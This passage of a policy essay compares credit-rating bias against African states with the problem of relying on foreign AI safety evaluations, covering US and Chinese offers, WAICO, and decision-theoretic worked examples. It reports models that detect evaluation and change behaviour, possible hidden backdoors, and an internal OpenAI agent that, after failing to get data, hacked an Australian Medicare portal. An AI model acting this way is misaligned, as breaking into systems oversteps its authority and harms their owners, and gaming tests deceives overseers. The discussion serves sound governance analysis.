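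Assa and Gevorkyan attribute the mismatches to "idiosyncrasies" in how the agencies work rather than mainly to bias. UNDP's *アフリカにおける借入コストの低減* (2023), a Japanese brief on the research, points out that one agency may underrate an African country that another overrates. A shared prejudice against Africa should push all three agencies' ratings in the same direction.

### Do agencies favour their own countries?

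Fuchs and Gehring found good evidence of home bias among rating agencies in general. They studied monthly ratings of up to 143 governments from January 1990 to June 2013. Their nine agencies were based in the United States, Japan, China, Germany, Canada and Cyprus. They converted the grades to a 21-point scale and estimated an equation that can be simplified to

rating = β × tie + economic factors + political factors + agency effect + month effect + error

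The "tie" is some link between the agency's home country and the country it rates, and β is how much that link changes the rating if everything else stays the same. If the two are the same country, β is 0.95, so agencies rated their own countries almost one notch too high by the standards they applied to others. The gap widened after the financial crisis began in September 2008:

| Tie | Effect on the rating after September 2008 |
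|---|---|
| The agency is rating its home country | 1.7 notches higher |
| The two countries share an official language | 0.8 notches higher |
| Their languages are 20 points further apart on a 100-point scale | 0.54 notches lower |
| The rated country's share of home banks' foreign exposure is 22 percentage points larger | 1 notch higher |
| Their populations differ more in ethnicity and race | No clear effect |

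Fuchs and Gehring still found a home bias when they compared different agencies' ratings of the same country at the same time. This comparison accounts for advantages that a country's economic data don't capture. For example, the United States may be a safer borrower than its data indicate because the world uses its currency.

Fuchs and Gehring expected that governments might put pressure on agencies at home, and some anecdotes supported this. For example, two weeks after Egan-Jones, a small American agency, downgraded the United States in 2012, the US securities regulator brought a case against it over its application for recognition. But the data only weakly supported the idea that political alliances affect ratings, and once they took language into account, the separate advantage for the home country was no longer statistically significant. They think analysts trust culturally similar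 countries more and so see the same risks more optimistically. Their direct evidence for this is limited, because they could test the role of trust only for one German agency's ratings of European countries.

Fuchs and Gehring found that local offices, a remedy African officials often request, did not reduce the effect of language differences on ratings for any of the four agencies they checked, including the three American ones. Such offices should have helped if analysts were biased because they lacked information. More analysts in Nairobi or Dakar might improve ratings in other ways, but this study gives little reason to expect them to remove the bias.

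### Is there a specific African penalty?

The big agencies are American, so a preference for familiar cultures could hurt many African governments, but it could hurt many Asian ones too. Fuchs and Gehring did not test for a separate African penalty.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether rating agencies underrate African governments. A German political foundation and the Leibniz Institute for Economic Research found in April 2026 that the three agencies underrate them by an average of half a notch to one notch, the Institute for Security Studies reports. But a month earlier, Megatrends Afrika reviewed existing research and concluded that quantitative studies had not shown a systematic penalty specific to Africa. Some found that agencies were harsher on emerging economies in general, while others attributed low ratings to weak governance.

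If the German estimate is right, and UNDP's link between ratings and interest holds, the countries in UNDP's sample overpay interest by about $1.5 billion to $3 billion a year. But a continent-wide bias would not explain why one country's rating falls while its neighbours' rise, a point made in a Ghanaian analysis published by MyJoyOnline.

The studies' findings also depend on what counts as bias. Agencies give richer countries better ratings, and the German study calculated that most African countries would need to become as rich per person as Mauritius to gain one notch. If poorer countries default more often, rating them lower is accurate. The ratings are unfair if agencies give income more weight than the record of defaults supports, or overlook low income more readily in countries they know well.

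### Would an African agency be fairer?

The African Union launched the Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA) in Mauritius on 7 October 2026, eight years after African leaders endorsed the idea. Xinhua's *AU-mandated Africa Credit Rating Agency officially launched in Mauritius* (2026) reports that the agency is private, funds itself and does not allow governments to own shares. AfCRA had been expected to issue its first ratings by June, so it launched behind schedule, and it has no track record yet.

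The ban on government shareholders removes one conflict of interest, but others remain. Megatrends Afrika reports that the African Union considers lower risk premiums "one of the prime indicators for success". An agency whose success is measured partly by a fall in Africa's borrowing costs has a reason to give generous ratings. The Peer Review Mechanism, which oversees AfCRA, has also taken sides in a rating dispute, supporting the African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank) against Fitch.

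The dispute over Afreximbank's rating shows that agencies can disagree without either side making up figures. In June 2025, Fitch cut the bank's rating to BBB-, estimating that 7.1% of its loans were bad. The bank's own figure was 2.44%. Almost all of the difference came from loans to the governments of Ghana, South Sudan and Zambia, which Fitch counted as bad and the bank did not. Moody's also downgraded the bank, but Japanese, Chinese and African agencies kept it in the A range, partly because they expected African states to support it. The African agency, GCR, belongs to Moody's, so ownership does not explain the disagreement.

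AfCRA's main difficulty may be getting investors to use its ratings. David Lubin of the think tank Chatham House asked whether Africa would be "marking its own homework". Chatham House's *Why an African Credit Rating Agency isn’t a good idea* (2025) argues that an agency covering only Africa will not help borrowers who compete with the rest of the world for money. AfCRA may also rate borrowers outside Africa, which would partly answer that objection. But Scope, which began rating European borrowers in 2012 as an alternative to the big three, still has less than 1% of the global market.

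Only 32 African states have ratings from the three big agencies, and AfCRA could be most useful to the more than 20 that don't. Even a slightly generous rating could give investors information they lack about those countries, provided AfCRA explains how it arrived at the rating.

### China's Dagong

The Chinese agency Dagong is a less encouraging precedent. It began rating governments in 2010, and its main shareholder was a former Chinese official. By 2013 it rated the United States five notches lower than Moody's did. It gave China, Russia, India and Brazil higher ratings than the American agencies did, and many Western countries lower ones. It kept China at AAA after 2011, although the standards it applied to other countries increasingly implied a lower rating.

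Dagong also had ordinary commercial conflicts of interest. In 2018 Chinese regulators suspended it from new rating business for a year after finding that it had sold consulting services to companies it rated. A Chinese state-owned company took majority control in 2019. Dagong gave China a rating agency independent of American firms, but the agency was still tied to Chinese interests.

A country's own agency is therefore likely to add a new bias without removing the old one. Both ratings together could still be more useful than either alone. If the American agencies rate a country 0.75 notches too low and its own agency rates it 0.95 notches too high, the average of the two ratings is only 0.1 notches too high. The errors offset each other like this only if they point in opposite directions and investors give both ratings similar weight. Fuchs and Gehring recommend that where rules require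 ratings, they should require more than one, ideally from agencies with different cultural backgrounds.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Governments have also tried to weaken the rules that make ratings hard to avoid. The agencies had given top grades to many risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and after it the US Congress told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. The securities regulator dropped them from its money market fund rule in 2015. In 2013, the EU set a goal of deleting references to ratings from its financial regulation by 2020 if it could find suitable alternatives, but its banking rules still use them.

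Even successful reforms can replace one kind of dependence with another. American regulators switched to the OECD's country risk categories for banks' loans to foreign governments. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, and African governments had no more control over its categories than over a rating from Moody's.

Private rules, such as those for bond indexes, can also keep ratings important after the law changes. Zawya reports that Afreximbank ended its relationship with Fitch after the downgrade but stayed in JP Morgan's investment-grade bond indexes because Moody's, another of the big three agencies, still rated it.

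### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI evaluation also has few suppliers, but for a different reason. Anyone can rate Kenya using mostly public data, as Trading Economics does, but persuading investors to pay attention is hard. Testing a closed AI model with its safeguards off requires the developer's permission. A new AI institute would need both that access and recognition, so independence could be even harder for it to achieve than for AfCRA.

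Credit ratings and AI evaluations both involve judgements that outsiders struggle to check. But researchers could detect a bias of about one notch in credit ratings because they had 23 years of data covering nine agencies and more than 100 countries. If two or three government institutes tested a few dozen models, they could have an equally large bias that nobody could measure. Ratings can also eventually be checked against whether governments repay their debts or default.

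The history of financial rules is a warning to states that want to give foreign AI tests legal effect. If a law names one institute, insurers and hospitals may name it in their contracts too, and repealing the law would not change those contracts. Dependence can also affect policy without anyone intending it. Some African governments turned down debt relief that international lenders offered in 2020 because they feared a credit downgrade, according to Assa and Gevorkyan.

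The comparison between credit ratings and AI tests is weakest on who has a reason to complain. African governments are objecting to their own grades, and any government would like a better one, so outsiders have reason to doubt their complaints. A state that relies on AI tests is usually reading a grade given to someone else. If it has no AI industry to protect, it gains nothing from falsely claiming that a foreign institute is too lenient. But it is also less likely to notice a problem, because a falsely reassuring test may have no visible effect until the model causes harm, whereas a government sees the effect of a harsh credit rating in its interest payments.

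Another difference is that borrowers pay for many of their own ratings and can take their business elsewhere, as Afreximbank did. Fuchs and Gehring found no sign that this inflates governments' ratings, although other research has found that companies get higher ratings when they pay for them. AI developers don't pay institutes such as AISI, but they have similar leverage over them because they can refuse access to their next model.

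A rated government also knows its own finances better than the agency, so it can point out specific mistakes. Moody's raised Nigeria's outlook from stable to positive in December 2023 after Nigeria challenged its accuracy, according to SAIIA's *Credit Rating Agencies in an African Context*. A ministry that doubts a foreign test of an American AI model has no comparable inside knowledge, so it would probably need the developer's help to show that the test was wrong.

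## Must a smaller state choose between American-led and Chinese-led evaluation?

The United States and China both want other countries to adopt their AI. Each offers equipment, technical standards and political support, but neither regularly gives third countries test results on its own companies' most capable models. A smaller state can combine what different countries offer, for example by running Chinese models on American chips and reading British test reports.

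### What the United States offers

CyberScoop reports that President Trump's order to promote AI exports aimed to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". From April to June 2026, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose export packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. It received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November the department picked 33 groups, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The programme's website describes the packages as the "menu" that US officials will offer foreign buyers.

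The chosen groups may get diplomatic backing, faster reviews of export licences and help finding federal finance. The department's list of the packages' contents does not include a government evaluation of the models, so a ministry that wanted one would depend on what the department's own testing centre publishes.

The programme ties technology to American standards, but mainly through how it selects sellers. The selection criteria include "cybersecurity architecture and standards alignment", according to *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. A country that buys a package gets those standards with the equipment, and may find them expensive to replace. MeriTalk reports that related American initiatives would send technical experts abroad and set international standards for new AI systems.

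Under an agreement with Qatar dated 23 November 2026, the United States will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in the country. The announced conditions that Qatar accepted cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers' identities. The announcement does not mention model testing, a right to American test results or a ban on Chinese models, though the full terms could contain more.

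The deal could still help Qatar to test models, because it supplies computing power. Setting aside 100 chips for evaluation would use 0.1% of QAI's allowance and be enough to run several large open-weight models. Qatar would then need the specialists, and it would have to monitor who used the chips. A week earlier the department had issued a rule to stop restricted users from reaching American chips through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

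The international network of institutes offers more help with the actual testing. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and Britain took over as coordinator in December 2025. Members compare methods and run joint exercises. But the network has only ten members, and a state gains little from shared methods if it has nobody to apply them.

### What China offers

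China's main diplomatic offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Seven more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November, when China announced that it had been the first to ratify the treaty (Xinhua).

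At WAICO's launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that every nation needs "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) analysed the treaty in August, and the functions he lists include building members' capacity, aligning technical standards, supporting open-source AI and matching supply with demand among members. He does not list testing models, and membership does not yet give a state any test results.

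The voting rules give China less formal control than the Shanghai address might suggest. Members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, with two-thirds of the members present. If all 38 states ratified, at least 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could then carry a decision, so China would have no veto. But the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras warns that a handful of members could make the early decisions. A state can leave with a year's notice.

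If WAICO did start testing models, it would have conflicts of interest much like those of the US Commerce Department, since it would judge products while helping members buy and sell them. It can also accept money from companies if its council approves, and earn revenue from cooperative projects. The treaty forbids contributions that would distort WAICO's purposes, but a developer's donation could influence an evaluator without anyone being able to prove it.

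China has also promised developing countries AI training, seminars, regional cooperation centres and an AI-based weather warning system. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks the organization (WAICO) mostly repackages what China was already doing with individual countries. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues in the same collection that training officials and setting standards gradually shape what people accept as best practice. Both could be right, since a course for Ethiopian regulators might be useful and also lead them to ask mainly the questions that Chinese regulators ask.

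### Chinese evaluation bodies

China's counterpart to the Western institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no central testing staff comparable to AISI's.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works on international evaluation standards. With Renmin University and the University of Cambridge, it led a study of how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2026, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*). Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions but worse on evaluation and verification, and fewer than 30% of the 24 (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The study recommends coordinating evaluations so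 that other countries can compare and review the results, and giving more countries the tools to run them. Its contributors include staff of the Chinese AI companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which might one day be subject to those evaluations.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer its public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. Neither Britain nor the United States has such a requirement. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, TC260-003, at least 90% of a service's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a separate sample of at least 300 questions that it should not answer.

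These tests are a poor substitute for a dangerous-capability evaluation. They mostly concern the content of answers, including political content, and a service could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That might be tolerable for rude or biased replies, but one set of workable instructions for making a pathogen could matter more than all the other answers combined. The rules also exempt services that companies do not offer to the public in China, so an export version may never undergo these tests. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their scores.

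### Does either side share results on its own companies' models?

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of the Chinese network, reported tests of Chinese and American models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. No model crossed the laboratory's warning threshold for hacking, but for most models the laboratory could not rule out that they had crossed the threshold in biology and chemistry. This is evidence that a state-backed Chinese laboratory can publish unwelcome findings about Chinese models. However, the laboratory set its own thresholds, and the models it tested are now old.

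The American centre's recent reports are mostly about Chinese models too. Between them, the two countries therefore supply more public test results on Chinese models than on American ones:

| Source | Test results for third countries | Standards or methods | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export programme | None listed | American standards, through the products | Technology, finance, diplomacy |
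| US testing centre | Mostly on Chinese models | Draft guides | None |
| International network | From joint exercises | Shared methods | Contacts between testers |
| Chinese registration tests | Names of registered services | Published limits | None |
| Chinese safety network | Some, from individual members | Proposed frameworks | Research contacts |
| WAICO | None yet | A mandate to align standards | Diplomacy, capacity building |

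A state would still need to find test results elsewhere, whether it joined WAICO to avoid American evaluators or bought an American package.

### Why open weights make the choice easier

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and anyone with the computing power and skills can test them. Thorough testing of the best closed models, which are American, requires the developer's consent and sometimes the US government's.

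A government can therefore use a Chinese open-weight model without relying on a Chinese institute's assessment of its safety. For example, if Kenya's health ministry wanted an AI assistant for rural clinics, it could have a local university test the exact version of a Chinese open-weight model that the clinics would use, in Swahili, and compare the results with the American centre's. The university could also test the public version of a closed American model, but the ministry would need foreign testers to find out what that model can do with its safeguards off.

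Open weights let a state check a foreign evaluator's claims. They do not make a Chinese model safer, and testers may fail to find a hidden backdoor even with full access to the weights. Some Chinese models are also closed, including some of Alibaba's largest Qwen models. A state would lose the ability to check evaluators' claims if Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models.

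The economist Alicia García Herrero, writing in the CEIAS collection, gives a reason to think Chinese companies might stop releasing open models. They struggle to charge much for a model that anyone can download, and competition has squeezed their profits. A state that built its whole testing policy around open Chinese models would be relying on a business strategy that may not last.

### What third countries actually do

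Many governments deal with both sides. Kenya was a founding member of the international network in 2024 and signed the WAICO treaty in July 2026. Brazil, which has its own institute, also signed. So did Serbia and Georgia, although both are candidates to join the EU and would have to adopt its AI Act as members. Caster considers Serbia's membership of WAICO a "wake-up call" for Europe, but WAICO sets no conditions for membership, and Magliveras describes nothing in the treaty that would stop a member from using American or European test results.

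The Gulf states have made different choices. Saudi Arabia signed a strategic AI partnership with the United States in November 2025, a year before Qatar's chip deal. Oman joined WAICO, according to TV BRICS. India set up its own institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains.

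Singapore has done the most to collect independent sources. It belongs to the international network and signed agreements on AI safety with Britain and the EU in November 2024. In April 2025 it brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on the research priorities in the Singapore Consensus. Few states could copy this, because Singapore has its own testers and so has something to offer in return.

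The public reasons for these agreements have little to do with test results. Ethiopia's ministry of innovation said joining WAICO reflected its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Qatar wanted chips. The agreements are therefore weak evidence of which evaluators these governments trust.

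They could still make a government hesitate to publish embarrassing test results for its partner's models later. Blablová suggests that abrupt changes in US policy on access to frontier models may make China look like the more predictable partner. Predictable access to a country's models is useful, but it is weak evidence that the country's evaluators are candid.

### The EU, the UN and Britain

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the alternatives. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to both American and Chinese models once they are on the EU market.

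Countries outside the EU benefit mostly indirectly. If the office makes a developer fix a flaw, the developer may fix it for customers everywhere. But the law protects companies' confidential information and does not oblige the office to send these countries its evaluations. A state such as Chile could ask for an arrangement like Singapore's, and would probably get methods and general findings sooner than full test records. The office's powers are also too new for it to have built a public record comparable to AISI's.

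The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has broader political legitimacy. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel reviews existing research and does not test models, so it cannot tell a ministry whether a model released last week is dangerous. It could help with less urgent questions, such as whether evaluators in different countries disagree because of bias or because they use different methods. Magliveras is generally sceptical of the UN's efforts and points out that neither the panel nor the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, can produce binding rules.

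Of the three, only AISI regularly publishes its own test results on frontier models from both countries. This makes it the most useful intermediary for a small state now, even though it needs American permission for early access. It also has less access to Chinese models than to American ones. It has tested American models before release with safeguards off, but its recent reports on Chinese models cover open-weight ones, which others can also test. If a Chinese company kept a dangerous model closed, AISI might know no more about it than any other customer.

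### What rivals can safely share

A smaller state would have less need to choose a side if the two sides tested models in comparable ways. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined how far the United States and China could work together without endangering their own security. They identify four risks:

1. Joint research could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general.
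2. It could help a rival to catch up.
3. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technologies.
4. It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers carry the third risk, because a good test question may reveal what a government knows about weapons. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols more suitable, along with research on verification, meaning ways of checking that others have kept their promises. The Beijing-led study also recommends cooperation on verification. Lara Thurnherr's proposal for sharing between institutes likewise puts standards in the safest tier, but she is also one of Bucknall's co-authors, so the two papers are not fully independent.

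Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. It could do so because both sides benefited and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A protocol for recording how long testers tried to break a model's safeguards might also meet both conditions, though the best attack they found would not.

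Cooperation between the two governments has been limited. Bucknall and colleagues mention a single dedicated dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Researchers have cooperated much more, and Chinese academics have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety since 2017. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper, argues that governments should cooperate on specific subjects before they try to agree on broad principles. It draws on 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, but China does not belong to the OECD or NATO, so the documents may overstate how much China would accept.

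Even a modest agreement on protocols would help third countries. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute both report that a model "resisted" attempts to misuse it, but one institute spent 20 hours attacking it and the other spent 400. A ministry that sees only the word "resisted" would treat the two results as equal. If both institutes had to report their hours, tools and success rates in the same format, the ministry could see which result was stronger without either institute revealing its methods. It would still have to trust the figures, so verification matters as much as a common format.

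## Is a possibly biased test better than no test?

A government that suspects a foreign evaluator of leniency still has to decide how to treat its reports. The right decision depends on how lenient the evaluator is, whether the government knows the extent of that leniency, and what the government would do without a report.

### A worked example

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous. An honest tester flags 80% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 5% of the safe ones. A lenient tester flags 40% of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones. If each of them tests 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous, these are the average results:

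| | Honest tester | Lenient tester |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Dangerous models cleared | 20 | 60 |
| Safe models flagged | 45 | 18 |
| Safe models cleared | 855 | 882 |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| Chance of danger after an adverse finding | 64% | 69% |

A clean result from the honest tester cuts the chance of danger by more than three-quarters, while one from the lenient tester cuts it by only about a third. But an adverse finding from the lenient tester is slightly stronger evidence of danger, because it multiplies the odds of danger by 20 (40% divided by 2%), compared with 16 for the honest tester.

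An evaluator's adverse finding about a company from its own country deserves more weight than its clean result. An evaluator reluctant to criticise a home firm will give it the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases, so the models it does flag tend to be those with the clearest problems.

The lenient tester's adverse findings are stronger evidence of danger only because it drops the weaker ones. If it dropped half of an honest tester's adverse findings at random, it would flag 2.5% of safe models, and a flagged model would have a 64% chance of being dangerous, the same as with the honest tester. If it withheld the most serious findings because they had military value, the ones it published might be weaker evidence of danger. Its clean results would be weak evidence of safety in every case.

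Political scientists have made a similar argument about advisers. Building on a 1985 model by Calvert, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. For example, a general who usually favours war might advise against an attack.

Voters seem to reason this way too. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that newspaper endorsements won votes for the recommended candidate, whether Democrat or Republican, but had less influence when the paper leaned toward that candidate's party than when it was neutral or leaned the other way.

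Readers often know their newspaper's politics, but a foreign ministry may not know how an evaluator's government feels about a particular company. The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 would normally be strong evidence of danger because it came from the company's own government, but the two were in a legal dispute at the time, which makes the order weaker evidence.

### What mistakes cost

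A state deciding how to act on a result also has to compare the harms of its possible mistakes. Suppose blocking a safe model does 1 unit of harm, because people lose its benefits, and admitting a dangerous one does 19. If the chance of danger is p, admitting a model does 19p units of harm on average and blocking it does 1 − p. These are equal when p is 5%, so the state should admit a model only if the chance of danger is below 5%.

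Without a test, each model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, so the state should block every model. It gives up the benefits of the 90% that are safe, an average loss of 0.90 per model.

If the state wrongly trusts the lenient tester as honest, it admits every model the tester clears and blocks the rest. Its average cost is

0.06 × 19 + 0.018 × 1 ≈ 1.16

which is worse than having no test. If it knows about the leniency, it sees that a cleared model still has a 6.4% chance of being dangerous. It therefore blocks cleared models too, and the cost returns to 0.90. The test has done no harm, but it has also been useless.

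The comparison changes if, without a test, the state would admit every model. The loss would then be 1.90 per model, and even wrongly trusting the lenient tester would reduce it, because the state would at least block the models the tester flags.

| Policy | Average cost per model |
|---|---|
| Rely on an honest tester | 0.43 |
| Block every model | 0.90 |
| Know the tester is lenient, and block anyway | 0.90 |
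| Trust a lenient tester as if it were honest | 1.16 |
| Admit every model | 1.90 |

A real ministry will rarely be sure which kind of tester it has, but suspicion alone is not enough reason to ignore an evaluator. In this example, the ministry should admit cleared models as long as it thinks the chance that the tester is lenient is below about 65%. If it thinks the two kinds are equally likely, following the results gives an average loss of 0.79, which is still lower than the loss from blocking everything.

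### When more information can hurt

The mathematician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that an ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse with more information, provided they know how reliable it is and are free to act on it. Someone who can see that a report is useless can ignore it. The result doesn't account for the cost of getting the report.

Real decision-makers may misjudge how reliable a report is. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives the example of a gamble that pays 20 or loses 30, so it is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 60%. A signal that raises the chance from 50% to 56% should not change the decision. But someone who overreacts and thinks the chance is now 62.5% will take the gamble and lose about 1.9 on average. With higher stakes, the loss from overreacting can be arbitrarily large.

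Underreacting to a test result is safer than overreacting. Whitmeyer cites earlier work showing that people whose beliefs move in the right direction, but not far enough, never do worse on average than they would with no information. A state that treats the lenient tester as honest overreacts to a clean result, because it thinks the chance of danger has fallen to 2.3% when it has fallen only to 6.4%. A ministry that is unsure how much to discount a clean result should therefore discount it too much rather than too little. It will waste some good information, but on average it won't do worse than it would without the test.

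A state can also lose the freedom to ignore a bad report. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows that more informative data can make things worse when a fixed rule determines how people act on it, such as a legal duty to act on the results of a safety inspection.

Suppose a law requires the ministry to admit any model with less than an 8% chance of being dangerous. Without a test, the chance is 10%, so the ministry blocks the model, and the expected loss is 0.90. With the lenient tester, the ministry correctly calculates that a cleared model has a 6.4% chance of being dangerous, but the law forces it to admit the model, and the expected loss rises to 1.16. The loss rises because the legislators set the limit too high.

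Iqbal and Rainforth give the exact condition for avoiding this problem. On a graph of the rule's expected loss against the chance of danger, the curve must never dip below a straight line between two of its points. The 8% rule fails because the expected loss suddenly drops from 1.52 to 0.92 when the chance of danger reaches 8% and the ministry starts blocking. A law that gives legal effect to a foreign institute's results is less risky if it lets the ministry refuse a model the institute has cleared.

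### Reassurance, politics and local skill

Competent regulators can be falsely reassured, as the foreign authorities that accepted the Boeing 737 MAX were. No government is publicly known to have admitted an AI model because of a lenient foreign test and later regretted it. Such a mistake would be hard to trace, because institutes such as AISI do not formally clear models.

A tester can give false reassurance without being lenient. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. An honest institute might therefore believe that it catches 80% of dangerous models when it catches far fewer, and foreign governments relying on its results would be misled too.

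A government might also use a clean result to silence critics at home. Britain's handling of mad cow disease is a precedent, although the experts were British. In 1989 scientists advising the government reported that the disease was most unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. A public inquiry later found that people had kept citing the report as if it had settled the question. In 1996 the government announced a probable link to a fatal human disease.

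There is less direct evidence that governments use foreign AI tests in this way. A minister with a clean result from a respected institute would find it easier to dismiss a local academic's concerns, and the academic might lack the access to the model needed to reply. But critics can use foreign reports too. When AISI publishes an adverse finding, an opposition party in any country can ask its government how it plans to respond.

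Reliance might also weaken a state's reasons to build its own testing skills. A state that trusts the lenient tester thinks it is losing 0.43 per model, so it sees no gain in switching to an honest local tester of the same apparent quality. Switching would actually reduce its loss by 0.73 per model. The state underinvests in local testing because it doesn't know how poor its current information is.

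There is some encouraging evidence against this argument. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Contact with a foreign evaluator seems to have helped those countries build skills. However, they may have already wanted to build them, and the evidence does not show how many other governments decided they didn't need their own testers because AISI existed.

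### What states without testers do

The example's least realistic assumption may be that a state without a test blocks every model. Few governments have a procedure for approving general-purpose AI models before release, so a developer can usually offer a new model to their citizens online at launch.

Governments have restricted AI services, but mostly for reasons other than dangerous capabilities. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, both times over personal data. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 as a security risk. None of these decisions depended on a test of dangerous capabilities. There appears to be no public case of a state without its own testers refusing a frontier model because of such a test's results.

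The clearest refusal on safety grounds was the June order from the United States, Anthropic's home state, which has testers. The US decision also applied to other governments, so they did not have to decide for themselves whether to refuse Anthropic's models.

Without a biased test, most states would realistically come closer to admitting everything (1.90) than to blocking everything (0.90). On those numbers, even a lenient test that the state wrongly trusts is an improvement.

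A government may also have good reasons to admit every model. If only 2% of models were dangerous, the average loss per model would be 0.38 from admitting them all and 0.98 from blocking them all. A state that knew the tester was lenient could still use its results. It would block flagged models, which would each have a 29% chance of being dangerous, and admit the rest, reducing the average loss to 0.25. A state that admits models by default can therefore benefit from adverse findings without trusting the clean ones.

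A falsely clean result can harm a state even if it would have admitted the model anyway, because the state may drop other precautions. For example, a hospital might stop requiring a doctor to check an AI system's advice, or a ministry might put off repairing its computers.

### Would refusing a model have protected Australia?

In September 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had hacked an Australian government system. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models.

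The agent found a way to make the server run commands without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare did not see the email until the next afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

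Refusing OpenAI's released products would not have prevented this breach, because the agent was internal and reached the portal over the internet from outside the country. A foreign institute's test of the next public model would not have prevented it either. A secure portal might have stopped the agent, and a prompt report would have let Australia fix the weakness sooner.

After the Medicare hack, Albanese ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the police, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Australia did not ban OpenAI's models. Two days before the announcement, Australia and 21 other countries had called for global oversight of AI. OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

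In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and warned that more incidents were likely. But it recommended that the government work more closely with AI companies, including through staff exchanges, and encourage them to do research in Australia to give the government more leverage over them. It also asked the government to consider requiring companies to report safety incidents by a deadline.

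The Australian government backed all 18 recommendations in November (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*). It also proposed an AI safety regulator (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). Australia is richer than most states and has its own institute, so its response is only a rough guide to what others would do. If Australia did not refuse the company's models after an attack on its own systems, a smaller state with fewer alternatives may be even less likely to refuse them.

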